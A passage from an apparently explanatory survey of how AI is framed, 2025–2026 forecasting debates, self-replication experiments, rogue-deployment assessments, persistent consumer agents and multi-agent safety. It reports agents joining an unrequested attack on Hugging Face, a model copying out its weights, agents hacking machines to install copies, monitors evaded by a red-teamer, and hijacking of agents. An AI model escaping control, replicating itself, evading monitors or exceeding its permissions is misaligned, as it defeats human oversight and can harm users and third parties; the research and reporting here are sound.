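A fourth group, Henry Farrell, Alison Gopnik, Cosma Shalizi and James Evans, rejected both the assistant and the superintelligence as models for thinking about AI. In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in March 2025, they argue that a large model is best understood as a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated.

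They compare a model to a market price. A price condenses many facts about supply and demand into one figure, so a buyer can act sensibly without knowing most of them, though it leaves out some things, such as the harm done by carbon emissions. A model condenses a huge body of text in a similar way. They write that someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants and the workers who rated the model's answers.

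This picture raises questions that the others mostly neglect. Models are most accurate in situations that are common in their training data, so they may make culture more uniform and serve unusual people badly. Writers need distributors, but distributors profit by paying little for their work, and a few companies own the largest models. Farrell and colleagues have in mind safeguards like the institutions that developed around earlier technologies, such as editors and libel law for print, or deposit insurance for banks. Those institutions appeared only because people worked hard to create them.

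This account is weakest when it moves from claims about models to claims about the systems built on them. Like the simulator view, it explains why a model can write as an agent without being one. In their May 2026 essay *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi again call it a category error to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making. But a scaffold can use a model to choose actions and then carry them out, whatever the model itself is like. The 2025 article also said that AI systems were very far from being able to act on a changing world and revise their beliefs about it. That claim is much harder to defend now that agents run tests, find their own mistakes and finish a week's worth of programming.

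Their comparison doesn't make AI harmless either. A bureaucracy can take away someone's house even though it has no mind of its own. In *Unresolved Debates on the Future of AI*, Helen Toner, who also worked on the study of early agents described above, uses the same comparison to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. She calls the tool view a very reasonable starting point but expects commercial pressure to produce systems it no longer fits. As a middle position, she suggests thinking of AI as an optimization process that may sustain itself, as a market or a bureaucracy does. Nobody can simply put such a process down like a tool, so it makes sense to ask what it is optimizing for.

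None of these authors discusses late invoices, but their pictures suggest different worries about the persistent invoice agent:

| Picture | What might go wrong | What to do about it |
|---|---|---|
| An agent (Harari) | Staff stop deciding which customers deserve more time | Reserve that decision for people |
| A tool (Margaryan) | Staff depend on it and nobody takes responsibility | Name a person who answers for each batch |
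| A normal technology (Narayanan and Kapoor) | A fraudster hijacks it through an email | Limit its access and monitor its payments |
| An early AI worker (Kokotajlo and colleagues) | A far more capable successor hides what it is doing | Work on alignment and slow the race to build it |
| A social technology (Farrell and colleagues) | It treats an unusual customer like an average one | Give customers a right of appeal |

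A company could sensibly do all five. The pictures conflict when money and political attention are limited, or when a safeguard, such as slowing down research, has large drawbacks that only one forecast justifies.

### What the two forecasting teams agreed on

*Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, published in Asterisk in November 2025, is a joint statement by the "AI 2027" and "AI as Normal Technology" teams, whom the computer scientist Nicholas Carlini brought together. At a workshop that July, some of them had looked for strong disagreements about the next few years and, to their surprise, found none.

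The two teams first agreed to define "strong AGI" as AI that would learn, adapt, act independently and coordinate at least as well as the best people, and would do virtually everything people do, but faster and more cheaply. Both said AI would be a normal technology until strong AGI arrived, and that if it arrived within the next decade, it would not be normal at all.

They also agreed that AI might soon beat experts on most existing tests but still sometimes fail to book a flight to Paris as late as 2029. They wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers and more technical expertise in government. They considered alignment unsolved, and said people should therefore treat every AI system as possibly misaligned and give none autonomous control of critical systems such as data centres or nuclear weapons. They said rapid, secret improvement in AI would be dangerous, though only one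 team expected rapid improvement.

Despite their very different forecasts, both teams underestimated how soon AI's form would change. They wrote that before strong AGI, AI would "mostly function as a tool" and wouldn't be able to operate autonomously for long periods. Within a year, agents could finish tasks that take people a week, and hundreds of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack that nobody had requested.

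### What each side said after the summer of 2026

Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to the Hugging Face attack and related incidents in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They admit that they paid too little attention to risks that arise while companies develop and test models before release, and that they were too confident companies would take basic precautions. They also say they underestimated how fast AI could improve at hacking because they gave too little weight to how uneven its abilities are.

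The first admission matters most for their theory. In 2025 they wrote that benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so they expected slow adoption to give society time to adapt. But the agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an evaluation. They needed tools, time and a way onto the internet, but they did not need to be deployed to customers.

Kapoor and Narayanan also think much of their view held up. The agents misbehaved visibly while they were still bad at hiding what they did and far from able to do serious harm, and the public reacted fiercely, as they would expect if danger grows gradually enough for people to respond. They say known methods of control would have prevented the attack, and want companies to be liable for what their agents do. They would spend extra money on control before alignment, but accept that controlling more capable agents is an unsolved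 problem.

In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Daniel Kokotajlo (2026) drew a different lesson. He told senators that automated AI research would involve swarms hundreds of times larger than the one in July, and that people would supervise them as a board of directors supervises a company, relying on explanations written by AI. He noted that the July agents had apparently received some alignment training and scored reasonably well on alignment tests. He called for AI companies to be far more open and to use less of their computing power for AI research, suggesting 10% as an example. He cited estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic each use about half of theirs for it.

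The attack supports part of each account. Better containment would probably have stopped it, as Kapoor and Narayanan say. But reassuring test results didn't predict what the agents would do, which is Kokotajlo's concern. The attack can't show whether containment would still work against much more capable agents.

Meanwhile, the forecasts moved further apart. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the pace in their scenario, a figure they revised to about 75% in July. In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, though it said anything from 1.3 to 3 times as fast wouldn't surprise it. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated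 from these estimates that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. They now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down. METR's estimate and the earlier grades measure different things.

Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, objects that METR's estimate concerns only the automation of AI research. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35 to 65% chance that by the end of 2027 AI would match or exceed top experts at virtually all intellectual work. That requires a further step, from AI research to every other field, and sceptics have always expected the delay at that step. Tadepalli also thinks more computing power for experiments probably explains some of Anthropic's acceleration. His first point is stronger because it would hold even if METR's number were exact.

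In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) defends the normal-technology framework "unless and until" there is a break such as AI rapidly improving itself. But he doesn't think any laboratory milestone could suddenly put everyone out of work.

### Which disagreements are about facts

Agreeing on the words can show whether a dispute is about wording or facts. If Harari and Margaryan both described the invoice agent as "a program that chooses and carries out actions", they might agree about what it will do to next month's accounts. They would still disagree about how people should think of themselves, which matters to Margaryan but isn't a prediction about the agent.

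The joint statement did this for the two forecasting teams, and a large disagreement remained. Using the same definition of strong AGI, three "AI 2027" authors gave median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035 for its arrival. Narayanan and Kapoor expected people to outperform the best AI in many jobs for at least another 50 years. The teams also disagreed about whether monitoring and restricted access could contain an AI more capable than the people supervising it. Events can settle both disagreements, though the event that settles the second might be a disaster.

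The word "normal" is itself disputed. Narayanan and Kapoor said from the start that a normal technology could transform society, and they later published a guide in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, to clear up common confusions about the essay. In *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, Watters (2026), who writes critically about technology in education, objects to the word as rhetoric, and her objection doesn't depend on expecting superintelligence.

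The July attack produced a similar argument. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described the agents as a series of "civilizations". Marcus reports in *Dwarkesh Patels's wildly popular but dangerously misleading account* (2026) that the neuroscientist Anil Seth called this description dangerously misleading. Despite objecting to the word, Seth agreed that the agents had done unexpectedly bad things and that companies must test and contain them much better.

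### Does the description change what people expect?

Many of these writers assume that the words matter because they shape what the public expects. The best data on how the public describes AI come from *From tools to thieves* (Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues, 2025). The researchers recruited 12,933 Americans through an online platform, roughly a thousand a month over twelve months between May 2023 and August 2024. Participants completed the sentence "AI is like…" and then answered questions about trusting and using AI. After removing unusable answers, the researchers sorted the remaining 11,790 metaphors into twenty main types.

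No type of comparison dominated. Tools and brains each made up about 10%, search engines 9%, and assistants and robots 8% each. Only 57 people compared AI to a thief.

To measure how human-like each metaphor was, Cheng and colleagues used a language model to compare the probabilities of different pronouns:

score = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)].

The metaphor "AI is a teacher" gets a positive score, and so counts as human-like, because the model gives "he is a teacher" a higher probability than "it is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the period. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became less common. The warmth implied by the metaphors rose by 41%, but the competence they implied fell by 8%. People were coming to see AI as friendlier, which is different from seeing it as an agent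 that might act against them.

The metaphors were only loosely related to trust. Age, sex, race and use of AI explained 12% of the variation in trust between people. The type of metaphor explained another 3 percentage points, and its warmth, competence and human-likeness another 6, which left about four fifths of the variation unexplained.

The study can't show that a metaphor changes anyone's mind, because someone who already trusts AI may call it a friend for that reason. Participants also chose their metaphor just before the questions about trust, which may have influenced their answers. The sample was American, and data collection ended before companies sold agents widely. Cheng and colleagues suggest that "tool" may be more accurate than "genie" or "god", but their data only show what people think of AI.

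Experiments are better suited to the question, because researchers can assign the description at random. Cheng and colleagues cite work in which people who read about crime as a "virus" favoured rehabilitation more than those who read about it as a "beast", and research in which people preferred AI systems presented through metaphors that implied less competence. A closer test is *Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (2020), in which Ziv Epstein and colleagues described an art-making AI system as either a tool or an agent. The wording changed how participants divided responsibility for the artwork. It could plausibly also affect who gets blamed for an accident, but a study of credit for art is weak evidence about the risk of a cyberattack.

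There is therefore only weak evidence that calling AI a tool or an agent changes how dangerous people expect it to be. Opinion polls about AI risk can't settle the question, because respondents may be worried for other reasons, such as reading about the July attack, losing work to a chatbot or distrusting technology companies. A better test would give two randomly assigned groups the same account of an incident, with "tool" in one version and "agent" in the other, and ask who was to blame and what might happen next. Repeating the questions a month later would show whether any effect lasted.

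## AI that keeps running or copies itself, 2023 to 2026

In 2023 researchers began to test whether an AI system could copy itself to other computers without a person's help. The newest models can if the target is easy enough. Meanwhile, companies started selling agents that keep running between requests, and millions of people signed up for them. In both cases, the system keeps working after the person who started it stops paying attention.

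### What changes when an agent doesn't stop

Suppose the persistent invoice agent checks its inbox every hour. It runs 168 times a week, and if the accounts office is open 40 hours a week, 128 of those runs happen while nobody is there. After 50 days it has run 1,200 times, so if its runs were independent, the earlier 70% chance of at least one serious unauthorised act would apply to this single agent.

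The runs aren't independent, though, because the agent reads its own notes. Suppose it misreads an email and records that a customer has until June to pay. A chatbot's mistake usually ends with the conversation, but this one affects every later run that uses the note. If a clerk reviews the notes once a week, a mistake lasts three and a half days on average, or about 84 runs. Hostile instructions can last in the same way. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, false claims lasted after OpenClaw agents saved them. A fraudster's account number looks like any other, so cleaning up the notes is hard if the agent didn't record where each one came from.

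The agent may also have started other processes, such as a scheduled job or a helper agent on another server. If any one of these can restart the others, a searcher has to find them all. With an independent 95% chance of finding each one, the chance of finding all of them is about 60% for ten processes (0.95¹⁰) and 0.6% for a hundred.

### The first tests

Self-replication, in which an AI system sets up further running copies of itself without a person's help, is the extreme case. Kinniment, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks*, tested how close AI was to it. They worked at METR, then newly renamed from ARC Evals, and they split the problem into four abilities:

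- making money
- using money or other resources to get more computing power
- installing the model and its scaffold on new machines, and improving them
- noticing that a plan has failed and trying another

The team left out the ability to steal the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained network. A leak or a human thief could supply the weights, and the team wanted a test that would still limit the risk if that happened.

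The team built four agents from GPT-4 and Claude and gave them twelve tasks, all of which it considered easier than replicating in the real world. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, such as finding a password in a set of files. One of the hard tasks was to trick a student who had volunteered into giving up a university password. One agent researched a different person with the same name and tailored its message to that person.

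When an agent refused a step on ethical grounds, a person rewrote the refusal as agreement, because the team wanted to measure ability rather than willingness. Kinniment and colleagues concluded that these agents were far from replicating on their own, but warned that their tests couldn't rule out replication by the next generation of models.

### What rogue replication would require

In November 2024 METR published *The Rogue Replication Threat Model*, which asked how AI agents outside anyone's control could grow into a large population. Its argument amounts to a chain of four conditions:

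1. The agents obtain a capable model, because a developer publishes it, a person steals it or an agent copies it out.
2. They earn enough to pay for computers, and somebody sells or rents computers to them.
3. They set up new copies faster than other people remove the old ones.
4. Enough copies survive when companies and governments try to shut them all down.

METR found no decisive barrier at any step in the chain. It estimated that agents with 5% of the market in one common kind of email fraud would earn hundreds of millions of dollars a year. It thought competent agents could probably hide most of their computers from the authorities.

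The third condition has a threshold at R = 1, where R is the average number of working copies that each copy makes before someone removes it. If R is 0.9, a single agent leads to about 1/(1 − 0.9), or ten, copies in total, counting itself, before the line dies out. If R is 1.1, the population grows more than a hundredfold in fifty generations. Defenders therefore only have to keep R below one, which doesn't require catching every copy quickly and is much easier than the perfect search needed under the fourth condition.

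The lack of a decisive barrier doesn't mean a disaster is likely. The conditions conflict, since a larger population earns more but is easier to notice. The fraud estimate is also weak, because the agents would have to compete with human criminals for that money while banks used AI to defend their customers. Fraud is hard to stop, but sales of advanced chips may be easier to control because there are fewer sellers to watch. A rogue population might therefore last for years on a small share of the world's computers. Its capacity to do great damage would depend on abilities that have little to do with copying.

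### The Fudan experiments

A month later, Pan, Dai and colleagues (2024) at Fudan University in Shanghai reported in *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* that AI could already replicate itself. They gave two freely downloadable models, Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen2.5, a scaffold that could run commands on a computer, and told each system to replicate itself as a running instance on the same device. A trial succeeded if a separate working copy was running at the end. Llama succeeded in five of ten trials and Qwen in nine.

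Some trials failed because the Llama system didn't account for the fact that a copy needs a running model. In one, it started a dummy server instead. Another system identified a possible conflict between two programs and shut down its own model, which ended the attempt.

The title claims more than the experiment supports. The model's files were in a folder on the machine, the hardware was ready, and nobody tried to stop the copying. Installing software from a folder is ordinary technical work. The experiment tested only part of the third of METR's four conditions.

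The same is true of the result that caused the most alarm, in which a system avoided shutdown by copying itself. The researchers, playing a bad actor, had added code that detected the shutdown signal and then told the system to replicate, which it did. This shows that a person could use self-replication to make a program harder to stop, but it isn't evidence that the model wanted to survive.

Neither model in Pan and colleagues' study refused in any trial, so the developers had apparently not trained them to treat the request as dangerous. Both models also managed to copy themselves, although OpenAI and Google had recently reported that more capable models couldn't, based on tests that split the task into parts. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025), the team's follow-up, argues that testers should set the whole task at once.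 That is good advice for testing the copying step, but the other conditions involve more than copying files.

### RepliBench

In April 2025 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, released RepliBench, a set of twenty kinds of task. They cover obtaining a model's weights and computing power, installing the model and keeping access afterwards. Some include conditions that the Fudan team had left out, such as passing a financial service's identity checks.

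On fifteen of the twenty, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, then a leading model, succeeded at least once in ten attempts more than half the time. This standard is generous, because a model that succeeds in only 7% of single attempts will succeed at least once in ten about half the time (1 − 0.93¹⁰ ≈ 0.52). Failed attempts have no consequences in a test, but a bank or a cloud company might notice them.

The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time on eleven of the tasks. By summer 2025, two models exceeded 60%. They did best at getting money and computing power, and worst at installing copies of themselves and keeping access to them.

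That pattern seems at odds with the Fudan result, where much weaker models installed copies easily. The two teams probably meant different things by installing a copy. It is much easier to install a model on a machine the researchers have prepared than on somebody else's. The institute says that its tasks are simplified too, and that models would be unlikely to succeed in real conditions, where they would have to complete the steps in order without anyone noticing. It had seen no model try to replicate spontaneously.

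### Copies that make copies

The strongest result so far comes from Palisade Research, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities. Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, published in May, told agents to break into another computer and install a working copy of a model there. Leaving out the runs in which an agent refused, the results were:

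| Model | Model it copied | Success |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 81% |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | 33% |
| Qwen3.5, 122 billion parameters | Itself | 19% |
| Qwen3.6, 27 billion parameters | Itself | 33% |

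Claude and GPT have no access to their own weights, so they copied another developer's model. Only the two Qwen models replicated themselves in the strict sense. The smaller one needs a single chip, which rents for about $1 to $2 an hour.

Air and colleagues also tested whether a copy could make another copy. They started a Qwen3.6 agent in Canada with a single instruction. It installed a copy of itself on a machine in the United States, that copy installed another in Finland, and the copy in Finland installed one in India. The chain took 2 hours and 41 minutes, and no person intervened.

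That was one demonstration. In repeated trials with the larger Qwen model, the success rate was 19% for the first copy, 9% for the second and 6% for the third. At those rates, about one attempt in a thousand would produce all three copies, and far fewer would if refusals counted as failures. But refusals aren't a dependable safeguard, because anyone who downloads a model can train it to stop refusing.

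Each copy took 30 to 60 minutes to make, while companies typically need about ten days to detect an intruder. A copy that tried one machine an hour for ten days would make 240 attempts. At a 6% success rate, it would produce about fourteen more copies, putting R far above one. This assumes that every machine it tried was as easy a target as those in the experiment. If fewer than about 7% were, R would fall below one.

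The real-world share is probably far lower. Each target had one planted weakness, no defences, and a login that the agent could find once inside. Each also had the powerful chips needed to run the model, which few servers on the internet have. The agents were told where to look, and Air and colleagues think finding suitable machines is the main obstacle outside the laboratory. That obstacle shrinks as good models get smaller.

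A model could also reproduce by training a successor instead of copying its own files. *Self-Replicating Language Models* (Hintze, 2026) finds that small models can pass on their abilities this way, with mutations, and that selection then improves them. This is still technically and economically out of reach for large models.

These results measure whether models can replicate, not whether they would try. In a 2024 experiment, Claude 3 Opus tried to copy out its weights in 35 to 80% of trials after training on documents that said it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests, compared with 0.5% without those documents. So the behaviour depends heavily on what the model has been told about its situation.

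An agent might also start copies simply because its task requires them. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a test in which an agent has to keep enough copies of a service running to meet demand while an automatic process keeps shutting some down. The danger is that the agent ignores a limit on how many copies it may start.

AI companies have become less inclined to treat replication as a warning threshold. Anthropic removed it from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays releases.

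### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

An agent that works inside an AI company has much less to do, because the model is already running there and the company pays for the computers. Two of the four conditions are met before the agent acts, so we can learn little about this case from the tests above.

In February and March 2026, as part of the assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI described earlier, METR examined whether the companies' own agents could start a rogue deployment, meaning a group of AI instances running without the authorisation or oversight of those responsible for them. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but that they didn't have the means to make it very robust. They could not have hidden a large deployment from an active investigation, or kept one going if the company had made shutting it down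 a priority.

The agents could do software projects that take experts days or weeks, but they were clearly worse at strategy, stealth and predicting an opponent's moves, which are the skills needed to survive a shutdown. The best models also had to write out their reasoning to solve hard problems, and monitors could read it.

The monitors were of mixed quality. A METR researcher spent some weeks inside Anthropic acting as a misbehaving AI, and disabled or fooled the existing monitors with modest effort. But the researcher planned the attacks in private notes, and monitors that also covered those notes would have caught the researcher almost immediately. Current models have no such private notes, so the same attack would be very hard for them.

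Motive has the weakest support of the three parts of METR's finding. The overreach that METR had found in real use was aimed at finishing hard tasks, not at gaining lasting power. A small rogue deployment could still start that way, for instance if an agent kept extra computers running to finish a job. METR expected rogue deployments to become substantially more robust within months because the missing abilities were improving quickly.

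### Agents that people chose to keep running

While researchers were measuring whether AI could get hold of a computer, people running OpenClaw in early 2026 gave it full access to their own machines and let their agents post on Moltbook. Companies soon offered products that were easier to set up, including Town and Instinct, which people direct by message.

Meta's Muse brought the idea to a mass audience. It became available on 8 September 2026, and by 21 October more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up an agent, according to *Mark Zuckerberg says over 10 million people used Meta's Muse* (Osmonbekov, 2026). Muse browses the web, sends email and books travel. A quarter of those who set it up use it daily, most often for shopping, and the average purchase is over $200.

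The Information's *Meta's Muse Tops 3 Million Weekly Users* cites internal figures from the agent's first weeks, when over 4 million people a week used Muse in some way and over 3 million gave it at least one instruction. So roughly a million people a week used it without giving it an instruction.

OpenAI launched its AI agent Dots for paying customers on 29 September. *OpenAI Unveils Dots, a Paid Work-Focused AI Agent, at Dev Day* (2026) summarises a test by the journalist Casey Newton, whose agent turned down a radio interview that clashed with his diary, answered his bookkeeper's questions and found a lease to help complete an insurance form. On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to subscribers who pay $20 a month, which Forlini (2026) describes in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* as part of its competition with Meta. In *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, OpenAI promises an assistant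 that takes on "ongoing responsibilities" and finds ways to help "before you ask". In one example, the agent notices that a television its owner bought a few weeks ago is now cheaper, and starts a refund request once the owner approves.

That approval step matters, as Matt Robb, an early Muse user, found when he asked Muse to handle an item he was selling on Facebook Marketplace. Muse agreed a price with a buyer, gave out Robb's home address and arranged a collection, and he didn't realise that anyone was coming. Sood (2026) notes in *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* that Muse may have been acting on permission Robb had already given. If so, the agent did nothing unauthorised, and the problem was that it used his permission later, when he wasn't thinking about it.

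Attackers also have reason to target such agents. In September the security researcher Patrick Wardle showed that malicious software already on a Mac could take control of the owner's Muse agent, and he used the agent to obtain the location of an iPhone linked to the account. Meta fixed the flaw within a day, according to *Meta patched Muse’s zero-day, but security teams still lack visibility* (Columbus, 2026). *Meta Muse can be hacked to access user private chats* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that two months later, researchers found a series of flaws through which a single malicious web page could expose a user's private chats. Both were demonstrations by researchers, and neither article describes a theft.

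### Escape or purchase

So far, agents that keep running because people asked for them have mattered far more than agents that escape human control. Millions of people have an agent of the first kind, and these agents' mistakes have already affected strangers. Escape is known mainly from tests in which researchers supplied the instruction, the hardware or the vulnerable target. Even in the July attack on Hugging Face, the large number of agents came from OpenAI's own evaluation, not from self-replication.

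Money explains much of the difference. A rogue agent has to earn enough to cover its running costs while hiding. Muse has an owner who wants it, and Meta plans to take a fee from the shops Muse buys from, which gives the company a reason to keep it running.

Purchased agents have done only minor harm, though, and counting incidents is a poor way to compare them with an event that might happen once and be very hard to reverse. They are also easier to correct. Meta could repair Muse for everyone in a day because it controls the software. OpenClaw is harder to correct because each owner runs a separate copy. A company can cut off a copy that relies on its model, but nobody can cut off one that runs a downloaded model on its owner's machine.

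The two routes may also combine. The replication tests mostly measure whether an AI starting from nothing could get money, computers and passwords. A persistent agent has all of these from the start, so an attacker who hijacked one, or an agent that began to ignore its owner, could skip the hardest steps. Employers would struggle to notice. Columbus found that companies' security teams had no central way to see what Muse could access on their staff's behalf. Without a full list of the agents in its offices, a company can't be sure it has stopped them all.

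## One agent or many, 2008 to 2026

Millions of people now keep an AI agent running, and these agents increasingly interact with one another. As early as 2008, researchers were arguing about whether advanced AI would arrive as one dominant system or many competing ones. Safety depends almost entirely on the system's goals if one dominates, but with many it also depends on how they behave toward one another.

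### Hanson and Yudkowsky

From June to December 2008, the economist Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued on Overcoming Bias, a blog they both wrote for. Yudkowsky expected one AI project to pull ahead, because he thought an AI good at designing AI could improve itself, and the improved version would be better at finding the next improvement. They called this sudden rise "foom", which gave LessWrong's *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* its title.

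Hanson expected many competing systems. He thought progress came from many small advances made in different places, and that a project could buy or copy most of what it lacked. In his post "Shared AI Wins", he argued that teams that shared their work would beat teams that built everything alone.

The two met again in June 2011 at the trading firm Jane Street to debate whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would quickly control a much larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists had. Hanson (2011), in *Hanson Debating Yudkowsky, Jun 2011*, reports that the audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 beforehand and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards. He put little weight on the result, since contrarians usually win such debates.

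Much of their disagreement was about speed. If AI's ability doubles every d months, a project that is m months ahead of its rivals is ahead by a factor of

2^(m/d).

If AI capability doubles every two years, a six-month lead makes a project about 1.2 times as capable as its rivals, an ordinary commercial advantage, but if it doubles every month, the same lead makes the project 64 times as capable. In METR's 2026 figures, the length of task agents can finish doubles every 3.6 months, which gives a factor of about three, a large lead but far short of control of the world. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* similarly says that if AI improves gradually, political and economic competition among many parties decides the outcome more than any single agent does. This calculation leaves out leaks and imitation, which Hanson thought would shrink the lead.

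So far, the evidence moderately favours Hanson on the number of competitors. A few companies sell models of similar ability, but nearly all of the thirty agent products described earlier run on three families of models. Hanson's technical expectations were less accurate. He thought AI systems learned slowly mainly because they knew so little, and he admired Cyc, a project whose staff typed in common-sense knowledge by hand. Language models do get much of their ability from an enormous stock of knowledge, but they learned it from text by one general method.

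### Drexler's world of services

Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether the competitors would be agents, as both sides of the 2008 debate had mostly assumed. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) objected that studies of superintelligence usually treated AI as a mind inside a rational agent, an idea researchers first developed as an idealised picture of human decision makers. He started instead from how companies make AI and what customers use it for.

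In *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, a talk from January 2019, he set out the reasoning as a chain of questions. AI systems come from research and development, and they provide services by performing tasks. Research and development is itself a collection of tasks, such as gathering data, proposing a design, training it and testing the result. Companies can automate these one by one, and each automated step makes the next service faster to develop. Eventually there are services for nearly everything people do, including developing new services.

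Each service produces bounded results with bounded resources in bounded time, as Lee (2021) summarizes it in *Implications of the Comprehensive AI Services Framework on AI Safety Research*. In the late-invoice company, one service might match payments to invoices and another might translate reminders. If the company starts selling in Portugal and has no service that can read Portuguese tax documents, it orders one from the service that develops services. That service collects examples, trains the new service, tests it, delivers it and stops.

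In this example, no single service can do everything, but the company can get a service for any new task, so the services together provide the general ability that people wanted from AGI. Drexler's slogan for comprehensive AI services (CAIS) was "The 'C' in CAIS does the work of 'G' in AGI". In his account, agents were one kind of product that the services could supply, but progress didn't depend on them.

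Drexler's model differs from Karnofsky's tool AI because a service may act without asking anyone, as long as it keeps to its task. The model also weakens Omohundro's argument about drives, because a service that finishes reading a document in ten minutes has little use for extra computers or for continuing to run afterward. Drexler thought that services could do whatever an AGI agent could usefully do, and that dividing up the work gave people more chances to test and compare the parts. For example, one service can propose a plan and another, built separately, can look for faults in it.

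### Will the services be joined into agents?

Drexler described his model as mostly descriptive and partly prescriptive. Its critics objected more to the forecast than to the prescription. *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), a summary of the report by the alignment researcher Rohin Shah, notes that because services can automate AI research, an intelligence explosion could happen before anyone builds a single general agent. The model therefore still allows the rapid change that worried Yudkowsky, but without a lone superhuman agent.

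Richard Ngo, another alignment researcher, had discussed the model with Drexler several times. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019) he called its ideas important but doubted many of its conclusions.

The main objection is that people will join the services together into an agent. Tallinn's master program, which turned Karnofsky's tool into an agent, could just as easily call a planning service, pass its plan to other services and repeat the process. There is also demand for such agents. A factory may want a bounded service for each job, but a buyer who just wants more money has an obvious use for an agent that can earn it without supervision.

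A defender of the model can reply that people can still inspect the parts of a joined system, and that its owner can see where the plan passes from one part to the next. That is an advantage over a single network, but only while somebody maintains the boundaries between the parts.

Four years later, Drexler thought his abstract model fitted reality quite well, although language models had turned out very differently from anything he had anticipated. Developments since then have only partly matched the model. A coding agent that takes one task, finishes it and stops is close to a bounded service, and companies do use AI to develop AI. But one general model now translates, writes programs and plans, so companies didn't have to develop a separate service for each. Persistent agents such as OpenClaw also run without the time limit that provided much of the safety in Drexler's services.

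### Patchwork AGI

Drexler's idea returned in December 2025 in a less reassuring form. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and three colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) argue that AGI might first appear as a patchwork, a network of limited agents that is generally capable even though no single agent in it is. They credit Drexler with the basic picture but focus on its dangers, chiefly that nobody may notice when such a network becomes generally capable.

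In one example, four agents produce a financial report. Agent A takes the job and asks agent B to find news and company filings. Agent C extracts the revenue and income figures from the filings, agent D runs code to analyse the trends, and A writes up the result. None of the four could have produced it alone. Shared standards for connecting agents to tools and to one another make such arrangements easier, because an agent can find and use a stranger's agent without a programmer having to connect them.

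The economic argument for using many models is that the best one is too expensive for most jobs. Suppose the best model costs 20p per job, a small specialised model costs 1p, and the small one can handle nine jobs in ten. A program that sends each job to the cheapest model that can do it cuts the average cost to 0.9 × 1p + 0.1 × 20p, or 2.9p. A company that saves 85% this way will probably keep the small models, so progress may consist largely of better ways to divide up work.

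A patchwork has no release date, so developers can't test it before release as they can a single model. Tomašev and colleagues suggest watching for groups of agents that routinely solve problems none of their members can solve, across a wide range of subjects, and for stable clusters of agents that exchange a lot of information. The change could be gradual, or sudden if someone introduces a better program for assigning tasks. The patchwork could also include people, and it would still count, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the objectives and hired people only for narrow jobs.

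The financial example is less convincing than the economic argument. One agent with a search tool, a document reader and permission to run code could write the whole report, so each of the four agents mostly lacks access rather than ability. Tomašev and colleagues noted that most models could handle only software tasks that take a person less than three hours, but within a year the best could finish a week's work. As single agents improve, a patchwork of them adds less ability. Differences in access will last longer, because a bank won't give its customers' records to an outside agent, however capable it is.

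A patchwork might also have something like aims of its own. The philosopher Christian List argues that firms and states are best understood as agents with goals. In an interview, *Q&A* (Franklin and Rachman, 2026), Matija Franklin, one of the patchwork team, asks him whether this applies to groups of AI agents. When a group votes, its view can differ from its members' views. Suppose three agents decide by majority whether to take a customer to court, and each will vote to sue only if it judges the invoice both correct and overdue.

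| | Is the invoice correct? | Is it overdue? | Go to court? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Agent 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Agent 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the group votes on the two reasons and then follows them consistently, it sues the customer even though two of its three members oppose it. Whether it sues depends on the voting procedure, which isn't a property of any one member. *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency* (2026) warns of a stronger version, in which several simple systems accidentally form a "super-agent" with abilities and goals that none of them has.

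### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Tomašev and colleagues draw on a report that Lewis Hammond and many co-authors published in February 2025, which sorts the failures of groups of agents by what the agents want:

- In miscoordination, the agents want the same thing but their actions don't fit together. For example, two of a company's invoice agents write to the same customer on the same morning, one offering a discount and the other threatening court. The customer pays neither until someone explains.
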